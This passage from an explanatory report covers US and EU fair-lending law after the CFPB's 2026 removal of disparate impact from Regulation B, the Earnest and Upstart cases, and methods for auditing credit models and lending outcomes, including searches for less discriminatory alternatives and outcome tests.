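| Separate cutoffs by race | Yes |
| Fairness shield that overrides decisions by race | Yes |
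| One lower cutoff for everyone | No |
| Removing names and pronouns from the file | No |
| Checking the stated reasons against the file | No |
| Running every file under the same two names and approving if either version passes | No |
| Counting approvals by group and alerting staff to a gap | No, unless staff then change individual decisions by race |

Under the CFPB's new official commentary on Regulation B, even a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that characteristic. The rule also covers attempts to help a group, so a lender that lowers its cutoff only in certain postcodes because most of their residents are Black would probably break it. Lowering the cutoff for everyone is much safer, since a uniform cutoff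 is hard to describe as a proxy for race.

Changes to lending policy can also help a group without using race. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, gives the example of untaxed income. Suppose one applicant receives $3,000 a month in untaxed disability benefits, and another earns $3,000 in wages but keeps $2,500 after tax. A lender that treats these incomes as equal underestimates what the first applicant can afford. Adjusting for tax helps everyone with untaxed income, and the lender doesn't need to know which group an applicant belongs to.

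Lenders still worry about looking for such problems. The complaint cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders may stop fixing disparities voluntarily, for fear that the CFPB would call the fix disparate treatment. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may estimate applicants' race for testing. The bureau declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which sets out the new rule, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain how to comply with other laws.

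### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Even a practice that met a legitimate business need could be illegal if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well in a less harmful way. The CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

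Suppose a lender refuses all car loans under $8,000, and the policy excludes far more Black buyers than White buyers while saving the lender almost nothing. The CFPB could have challenged the policy for its effect under the old regulation, but under the new one it would have to show that the lender intended the minimum as a stand-in for race.

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on a phrase that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. That phrase describes a result rather than a motive. ECOA has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics. The CFPB concludes that Congress prohibited only disparate treatment, and that the earlier regulation had relied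 entirely on congressional reports instead of the statute.

Critics answer that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress wrote ECOA soon afterwards with *Griggs* in mind. They also note that the Court held that a second part of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans and similar transactions, covers disparate impact even though, like ECOA, it has no wording about results. The CFPB replies that this part has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

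Critics and the CFPB also disagree over ECOA's punitive damages provision, which tells courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional." Critics read this as a sign that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the word may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

Earlier court decisions don't settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts found that it does, with little analysis of the text, and two others assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but a failed bill is weak evidence of what an older law means.

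### Would disparate impact force lenders to balance by race?

The CFPB also argues that liability for disparate impact encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, which would itself be discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the bureau gave no example of this from five decades of enforcement. The Alliance adds that credit is not limited to a fixed number of borrowers, so removing an unnecessary barrier helps some without hurting others.

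Which side is right depends on how the lender closes the gap. Correcting the treatment of untaxed income takes nothing from anyone. But in the earlier example of two groups, the cheapest way to meet equal opportunity was to deny 100 more people in group A, 80 of whom would have repaid. A lender that used such a guardrail to avoid liability would be doing what the CFPB fears. The CFPB's concern is a good argument against some remedies, but a weaker one against asking lenders to justify policies that cause a gap.

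Critics of the rule also argue that disparate-impact liability is especially important for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB is concerned that this liability could burden developers and discourage models that would extend credit to more people. The critics' argument is strong for machine-learned models, which can disadvantage a group through a combination of inputs that nobody chose for that purpose. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination may also give lenders a reason not to test their models, because it is harder to accuse a lender of intending a gap it has never measured.

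### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, and they say they have already lost work because of the rule. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but their account is also some evidence that lenders are testing less.

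According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The judge's timetable for written arguments began on 29 September and runs into December, so a decision before 2027 seems unlikely.

On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed another suit, in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the suit challenges all three parts of the rule: disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs.

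Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. A borrower could still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, and the court would have to decide whether the statute allows it. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, so a borrower who wins on that question might still get no damages.

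### What still applies

Disparate treatment remains illegal for every kind of loan, including when a lender deliberately uses a proxy for a protected characteristic. If a language model approves an application under a White name and denies the same application under a Black name, the lender cannot use the change to Regulation B as a defence.

For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, because a regulation cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. But under that decision, a difference in approval rates isn't enough on its own to support a claim, and the person suing must identify the policy that caused it.

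Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many of these cases, which leaves them mainly to private plaintiffs and the states. A 2025 executive order calls for ending the use of disparate impact as far as possible in every area of law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 7 August 2026).

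New Jersey has gone furthest in the other direction. In December 2025, its civil rights division adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers home lending and automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association claims that the rule lets people challenge a lender with national or census figures instead of data on its own applicants, then requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory policy would have worked. It argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to base decisions on race, which federal law forbids.

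A lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative that applies the same rule to everyone, so the association's conclusion that lenders must use race does not follow. The association may be right, however, that lenders cannot easily predict a claim based on census figures.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies that use AI for lending and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review.

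### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has already applied existing law to an AI lending model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The claims are allegations because the case settled without a trial.

One of Massachusetts's allegations was that using the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. Suppose two graduates have the same income and credit score, but the rate is 3% at one's college and 12% at the other's. A model that uses the rate will treat the second graduate as riskier because of other students' defaults.

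Earnest also had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically denied applications based on immigration status. Much like a simple guardrail, it was a fixed rule applied to every application. The state objected to the rule itself, so applying it consistently was no defence.

The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, failed to test them for disparate impact and sent applicants inaccurate reasons for denial. A guardrail that compared the stated reasons with each applicant's file might have caught some of the inaccurate notices, but not the problem with the college default rate.

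Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the default rate and the Knockout Rule. It must also take steps to reduce the risk of unfair lending, adopt written policies on its use of AI, and report regularly to the state. Testing for disparate impact is the obvious first step, since one of the complaints was that Earnest had not done it. The case rested partly on state consumer protection law, so the CFPB's change to Regulation B would not prevent Massachusetts from bringing a similar case.

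### The duty to give reasons

The CFPB's rule left in place the duty to send an adverse action notice. A lender generally has 30 days after it receives a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, so if a guardrail holds a decision for review, the review has to finish within that time. If the lender denies the loan, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

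The reasons must also be the ones that actually affected the decision. For a scorecard, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this example, the lender would list payment record first and card balances second:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
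|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Card balances | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 14 | 2 |

A machine-learned model has no fixed points to compare, and a language model may give made-up reasons for a denial or leave out the real one. A lender that copies those reasons into its notices may therefore break the law even when the denial was justified.

A lender has almost no way to write an honest denial notice when a fairness shield has turned an approval into a denial. The true reason is the applicant's group, and stating it would amount to admitting disparate treatment. Giving "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason would be false, because the model had approved the applicant with that ratio. A lottery for applicants who score between two cutoffs creates a milder version of this problem, since the true reason for a denial is partly that the applicant lost a random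 draw.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

EU law restricts automated credit decisions more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent, but that person can still ask for human review and contest the decision.

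The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to credit scores in December 2023. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders but did not make loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding human review as a guardrail if the reviewer almost never departs from the score.

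The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine training data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. That could make group comparisons easier than in the US, where lenders often lack such data. But this permission does not extend to setting a different cutoff for each ethnic group, which EU equality law would generally treat as direct discrimination.

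## What can auditing the training data and the model fix that a filter cannot?

Unlike an output guardrail, an audit of the training data and the model can lead a lender to correct its records and predict repayment better. A lender can also use information about race while building a model, then apply the finished model the same way to everyone. This probably carries less legal risk than changing individual decisions by race.

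The most detailed public example involves Upstart, a US platform whose model approves and prices consumer loans for partner banks, based partly on applicants' education. Two advocacy groups objected that this could hurt graduates of historically Black colleges. In 2020 they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) is the third of the firm's four public reports on Upstart.

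### What a data audit checks

The auditor first counts the people in each group. Upstart did not ask applicants their race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counted as half a person in each group. Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

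The auditor should also count defaults, since a group can have many borrowers but few defaults for the model to learn from. In the German bank data from *The price of a weak shadow variable*, a group that made up 10% of borrowers and defaulted at the average rate would have only about 17 defaults.

Next, the auditor checks how the lender defined the labels. "Default" might mean one missed payment in some years and a written-off loan in others. Unfinished loans have no final outcome to label, so *Hidden Tails* leaves them out of its LendingClub data. Records can also differ between accepted and rejected applicants. LendingClub's data give a credit score for rejected applicants but only the midpoint of a score range for borrowers, and a model trained on both could treat that difference in recording as a difference between the applicants.

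To find who is missing from the training data, the auditor compares borrowers with all applicants. In the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 applicants each, the lender has repayment records for 780 people in group A but only 560 in group B. Upstart's training data also left out people who turned down an approved loan.

The auditor then tries to predict protected characteristics from the model's inputs. Relman Colfax compared these predictions with random guesses based only on the size of each group. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the predictions include more of a group's members and fewer people outside it.

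| Characteristic | Random guesses | Logistic regression on Upstart's inputs | Random forest on Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter in practice. The result for race may be too reassuring, because mistakes in the estimated race labels would make race look harder to predict than it is. The test also cannot show which combinations of inputs Upstart's own model forms internally.

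Finally, the auditor compares how often each group's records contain errors. Suppose the auditor checks 200 files from each group against bank statements and finds overstated debts in 10 files from group A and 30 from group B. The lender can correct the records and retrain the model. An output guardrail that checks the reason for a denial against the applicant's file would miss this problem, because "too much debt" would match the overstated debt in the file.

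### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders could learn whether the applicants they deny would repay by approving some of them at random, but this costs money and takes years, so they more often estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does this before comparing groups on measures that depend on repayment.

The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about whether denied applicants would have repaid. In group B, the lender knows that 480 of its 560 borrowers repaid, but not how many of the 440 people it denied would have. If none would have repaid, the lender approved all of B's good borrowers. If all would have, it approved only 480 of 920, or 52%. The same calculation for group A gives a range of 77% to 100%. The lender therefore cannot tell from repayment records alone which group's good borrowers it treats better. *Identification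 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such incomplete records can reveal about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

A model trained only on approved applicants can also seem to confirm the lender's past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, applied such a model to 264 rejected applicants. The model rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium risk and none as low risk. The paper takes this as evidence that the rejections were not arbitrary. But the training data included no repayment records for rejected applicants, so the result shows only that these applicants resembled the riskier approved borrowers.

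### Reweighting the records

Reweighting makes some past applicants count more than others in training. One common version gives each person this weight:

weight = share in their group × share with their outcome / share with both

In the two-group example, half of all applicants are in A, 70% of all applicants would repay, and 40% are both in A and would repay. The weight for repayers in A is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875. (This assumes that the lender somehow knows the outcome for everyone.)

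| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| A, would default | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B, would repay | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| B, would default | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data, 70% of each group repays, so a person's group alone does not help predict whether they will repay. But the model may still treat the groups very differently. The next table shows how retraining on this data changes the four scores from the earlier example. The result depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups, for instance by postcode.

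| Old score | New score, if the model cannot tell the groups apart | New score in A, if it can | New score in B, if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

If the model cannot distinguish the groups, training it on perfectly balanced data changes no decisions. The lender still approves everyone above 0.75, which is 78% of A and 56% of B.

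If the model can tell them apart, the lender denies the 180 people in A whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A's approval rate drops to 60%, close to B's, but nobody in B gets an additional loan. Of the 180 people denied, 144 would have repaid. The lender loses 36 of its 780 units of profit, assuming as before that a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns.

This kind of reweighting assumes that the recorded difference in repayment is wrong, or that the lender should ignore it for some other reason. If the difference is real and the other inputs don't fully explain it, reweighting makes the model less accurate. If the records are wrong, correcting them is better than reweighting when possible. For example, if the lender mistakenly recorded 100 good borrowers in B as defaulters, reweighting would also raise the scores of people who resemble B's real defaulters, while correcting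 those 100 records would not.

### Changing the inputs or the training goal

A lender can also drop or replace an input. Before the monitoring began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax did not test how much these changes helped.

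Relman Colfax checked whether the inputs that predicted a borrower's age were useful for any other reason. It had the model trained separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or older, with and without those inputs. The inputs improved predictions within at least one age group, so they were not just proxies for age. Upstart nevertheless agreed to cap some of them more tightly. If a lender caps the time since graduation at 20 years, for example, the model can't use it to distinguish a 45-year-old from a 70-year-old who both graduated at 22.

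Constrained training changes the goal instead of the data. An ordinary model minimises its prediction error. A constrained one might minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where a larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy for a smaller gap. The lender needs group data for training but not for new applicants. In a related method, a second model looks for group disparities in the first and provides feedback that reduces them. Upstart told Relman Colfax that it had developed a version of this. But it planned to use it for gaps in approvals only when a group's approval rate was less than 80% of the comparison group's, citing the cost. Relman Colfax recommended using it below 90%.

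### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model or rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the current one, but with a smaller gap between groups. Such alternatives can exist because many models predict about equally well but make different mistakes. The lender in the two-group example wrongly denies 80 good borrowers in group A and 120 in group B. A model that denied 114 in A and 86 in B would make the same number of mistakes, but it would approve about 86% of good borrowers in each group. The lender can look for such a model by training several with different inputs, settings or random starting points.

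*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that companies should have to look for one. The paper was written before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, tested how often they could find one. They used three public datasets, two kinds of original model and three situations, such as a stricter lending standard, which made 18 audits. In each, a program looked for the simple weighted formula with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers denied. The formula also had to deny no more good borrowers overall, and approve no more defaulters, than the original model. (They allowed an extra half a percentage point on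 each when the original was a random forest.)

The program found an alternative in all 18 audits. In one audit, which used data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the gap between people with thin credit files and others fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Having a thin file is not a protected characteristic, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one in internal audits.

Gillis and colleagues then tested the alternatives on data that the program had not used. The gap was still smaller than the original model's in 15 of the 18 audits. In the FICO example, the gap fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points, although the alternative denied slightly more good borrowers and approved slightly more defaulters.

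Keeping the lender's losses down was harder. In 15 of the 18 audits on the new data, the alternatives approved a larger share of defaulters than the original models did. In one audit of the German credit dataset, that share rose from 34.4% to 62.3%. That dataset has only 1,000 people, so a lender with more records would probably do better. Still, most of these alternatives would not meet the original conditions on new applicants.

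*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains why results on existing data can mislead. Someone could write a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, and the same share of each group among more recent applicants. It would score perfectly on both sets of data but be useless for anyone else. The paper concludes that courts should consider how a proposed model is likely to perform in future, and be more sceptical of complicated models. In the paper's tests, random retraining sometimes reduced the gap in approval rates between groups on new data without reducing accuracy.

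A search also needs a stopping point. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose that a lender stop when the expected benefit of one more model is less than its cost. If training a model costs $2,000 and the lender values a one-point smaller gap at $100,000, it should stop once the next model is likely to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. On public credit and housing data, the gain per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and was tiny in several cases after fewer than ten.

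That is encouraging about cost, but it applies only to repeating the same training process. Better inputs might help even when retraining from a thousand more random starting points would not. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, also recommends comparing different types of model.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Relman Colfax looked for an alternative for Upstart because the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for White applicants. The search tried many combinations of inputs and settings. Two of the resulting models show the choice Upstart faced:

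| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 narrowed it more and brought every tested group to at least 90%. The profit figures assume the existing model's forecasts are correct, but all three models predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, so the real losses could be smaller.

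Relman Colfax favoured Model 2, arguing that a difference of 4.8 points might not matter in practice because Upstart's average error would typically vary by about 10 points from one test sample to another. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. (Upstart's error measure also counts mistakes about who will repay early.) However, Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished and never adopted Model 2.

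A test on later loans gave some support to this view. Relman Colfax trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because the firm had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to remove. It also measured only accuracy, not whether the smaller racial gap would last.

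Upstart rejected the 10-point standard, and the two sides never agreed, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same samples. Suppose the existing model's errors on three samples are 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 105, 115 and 125. The alternative's average error, 115, is within the existing model's range, but the alternative has a larger error on every sample.

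Upstart's method is therefore better at showing whether one model is more accurate, but it cannot show whether the difference is large enough to justify keeping a bigger racial gap. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, because they have usually built the existing model to do well on that measure.

Other lenders are often more flexible. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Emily Black and colleagues, some of them at the nonprofit Upturn, interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending and found that search methods varied widely. A few participants described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports similar limits, and also reports that some lenders test whether the alternative still beats an earlier version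 of their own model. That test seems reasonable, since the lender was once willing to rely on the earlier version.

An alternative model can also help one group at another's expense. In an example from Relman Colfax, a new model raises the approval rate for Black applicants from 68% to 88% of the rate for White applicants, but lowers the rate for women from 99% to 98% of the rate for men. Relman Colfax would accept this model because the ratio for women remains well above the 90% limit, though a lender that refused to let any group's ratio fall would reject it.

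### Language models and the way lenders use a model

A lender usually cannot audit the training data of a general-purpose language model, because developers rarely give customers access to it. The lender can check any loan files it uses for further training or as examples in the prompt, but otherwise it can only test the finished model.

Even a complete audit of the training data would not show how a lender uses the model. Upstart's partner banks set their own limits on interest rates. If the model gives an applicant a rate of 28%, a bank with a maximum of 25% will deny the loan, while one with a maximum of 35% will offer it at 28%. If the model gives Black applicants high rates more often, the first bank will have a larger racial gap in approvals and the second a larger gap in interest rates. To find either gap, an auditor needs to know what each bank offered its applicants.

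## What do audits of real lending outcomes find?

An audit of lending outcomes examines whom a lender approved, what it charged and who repaid. It measures the combined effect of the model, any guardrails and the staff. But an auditor can't change only a real applicant's race, as researchers do when they test language models, so it is harder to tell whether racial gaps in outcomes come from different treatment or different risk.

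Auditors mainly use three methods. They compare denial rates or prices among applicants with similar risk, compare a lender's decisions with those of a system that ignores race, or use the economist Gary Becker's outcome test to check whether one group's loans are more profitable or default less often.

### Comparing applicants with similar risk

The study by Bhutta and colleagues mentioned earlier covered nearly 9 million applications for standard 30-year mortgages. Lenders denied 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the White ones. A regression then estimated how much of the gap remained among applicants with similar files:

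denied = gap × Black + effects of credit score, debts, income and other facts + error

The table shows how much more often lenders denied each group than White applicants, in percentage points.

| What the comparison holds constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The automated system's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount, co-applicant, lender, county and month | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

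The recorded facts explain more than three quarters of the gap for Black applicants but none of the gap for Asian applicants, who had a higher average credit score than White applicants.

An audit can overstate discrimination if it leaves out savings or other facts that lenders consider, but adding more facts can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that an audit that controls for neighbourhood would miss discrimination by a lender that refuses loans to whole Black neighbourhoods. Bhutta and colleagues controlled for location only by county, so their comparison could still detect redlining within a county.

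The method also takes applicants' finances as given. If someone lost a job because of discrimination and then fell behind on a credit card, the audit treats the resulting low credit score as a legitimate reason for denial.

### Comparing lenders with a race-blind system

The race-blind automated underwriting systems recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. If lenders had always followed these recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 points, so removing human discretion would have done little to close it.

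But lenders did not always follow the recommendations. Among applicants with similar files, they were more likely to deny minority applicants the system had accepted and to approve White applicants it had not accepted. This could reflect bias, or facts about the applicants that are missing from the data.

Bhutta and colleagues looked for the effect of facts missing from their data by comparing the systems' recommendations for applicants whose recorded finances were similar. The systems still turned down Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than White applicants. Because the systems cannot use race, the difference must come from something else in the file, such as savings. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so missing facts of this kind are a weaker explanation for the remaining gaps in their denial rates. Lenders often attributed these groups'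 denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify.

The gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third, which also suggests that relevant facts are missing from the data. Stricter lenders had fewer seriously late payments on government-backed loans, even among borrowers with similar recorded finances, so their extra standards probably reduced risk. But this pattern does not rule out bias, because a lender that denies more people also has more opportunities to treat them unequally.

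The remaining gap for Black applicants was about 4 points at fintech lenders and 2 points at others. Fintech lenders automate more of the process, so the gap should be smaller there if biased staff caused it. The gap was also no larger in places where a few lenders dominate the market. It was slightly larger in places with more racist Google searches, but so was the gap in the automated recommendations.

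Denial rates don't measure other kinds of unequal treatment. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were more likely than similar White borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Bhutta and colleagues found no consistent evidence that lenders discouraged minority customers from applying or understated their incomes.

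### Do minority borrowers pay more?

Mortgages insured by the government or guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac are useful for studying prices because the lender bears little of the default risk, so it has little reason to charge one borrower more than another for that risk.

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) covers mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). It found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The higher rates cost them an estimated total of over $450 million a year. The gap at fintech lenders was about the same as at traditional lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on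 FHA refinance loans from 2018 and 2019.

The interest rate is only part of the price, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called points, to lower it. Suppose two people each borrow $300,000. One pays $3,000 in points for a 6.25% rate, while the other pays no points and gets 6.5%. The second borrower has a higher rate but may not have a worse deal.

In separate work, Bhutta and Hizmo, two of the Federal Reserve economists behind the denial study, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers had interest rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher than White borrowers but paid fewer discount points, which offset the difference, according to *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020). This weakens the case that lenders were overcharging these borrowers, although it matters whether lenders offered everyone the same choices.

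Bhutta and colleagues found small unexplained differences in both rates and fees in their 2018 and 2019 data. On a $200,000 loan, Black borrowers paid about $40 more in upfront fees and Hispanic borrowers about $80 more. The unexplained difference in interest added only $1 or $2 to the monthly payment.

### The outcome test and borderline applicants

An auditor can use Becker's test without knowing everything the lender knew. As *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains, Becker reasoned that if a lender applies one standard to everyone, its minority and White borrowers should repay equally often, even if minority applicants are riskier on average. A higher repayment rate among minority borrowers therefore suggests that the lender held them to a stricter standard.

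This reasoning works for borderline applicants, but an auditor usually sees the average for all borrowers in each group. Those averages can differ even when the lender uses the same standard for every group, a problem called infra-marginality.

In the earlier two-group example, the lender used the same cutoff for both groups, and 20% of the borderline borrowers, who scored 0.80, default in each group. Group B's approved borrowers default more often overall (14.3% against 7.7% for group A) because B has more borderline borrowers. Someone using a simple outcome test, which compares only the overall rates, would wrongly conclude that the lender was lenient towards B.

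The averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender starts rejecting half of the B applicants who scored 0.80, for no good reason, but still approves everyone in A with that score. B's approval rate falls from 56% to 38%. Its default rate falls only to 11.6%, still well above A's, so the test would still indicate leniency towards B.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a more cautious version that reports discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's borrowers also repay more often. In the two-group example, B has fewer approvals but more defaults, so the combined test does not report discrimination against either group. But it also misses the problem when the lender turns away half of B's borderline applicants.

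Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive result is reliable if one group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. They found that this condition approximately held in four areas, including applications to an online lender. It does not hold in the two-group example, where B's share rises from 47% of applicants who scored 0.40 to 67% of those who scored 0.80, then falls to 25% of those who scored 0.96.

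When the condition fails, even the combined test can be wrong. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay. Both groups face the same standard, but the test would report discrimination against the second group because its members' chances of repaying are more spread out.

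Evidence from policing suggests that the choice of test matters. Gaebler and Goel (2025) report that the ordinary outcome test indicated discrimination against White people at a third of California's large police agencies. When they used the combined test, they found consistent evidence of discrimination against minorities.

### What a lender earned from each group

Profit can be a better measure than defaults when a lender adjusts its interest rates for risk. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and recovers nothing after a default. It must charge 12.5% if the chance of default is 4%, and 35% if the chance is 20%:

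0.96 × 1.125 = 0.80 × 1.35 = 1.08

Both loans earn 8% on average, so having a larger share of risky borrowers doesn't by itself make a group more or less profitable. If loans to one group earn more, the lender may be charging that group too much for its risk.

Coots and colleagues applied this test in their audit of a US online platform, using three-year personal loans from 2019. They had every input to the platform's risk model, the return the platform aimed to earn on each loan, and the borrowers' monthly payments. From the payments, they calculated the annual rate of return on the money lent to each group.

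| Borrowers | Average annual cost of the loan (APR) | Share who defaulted | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

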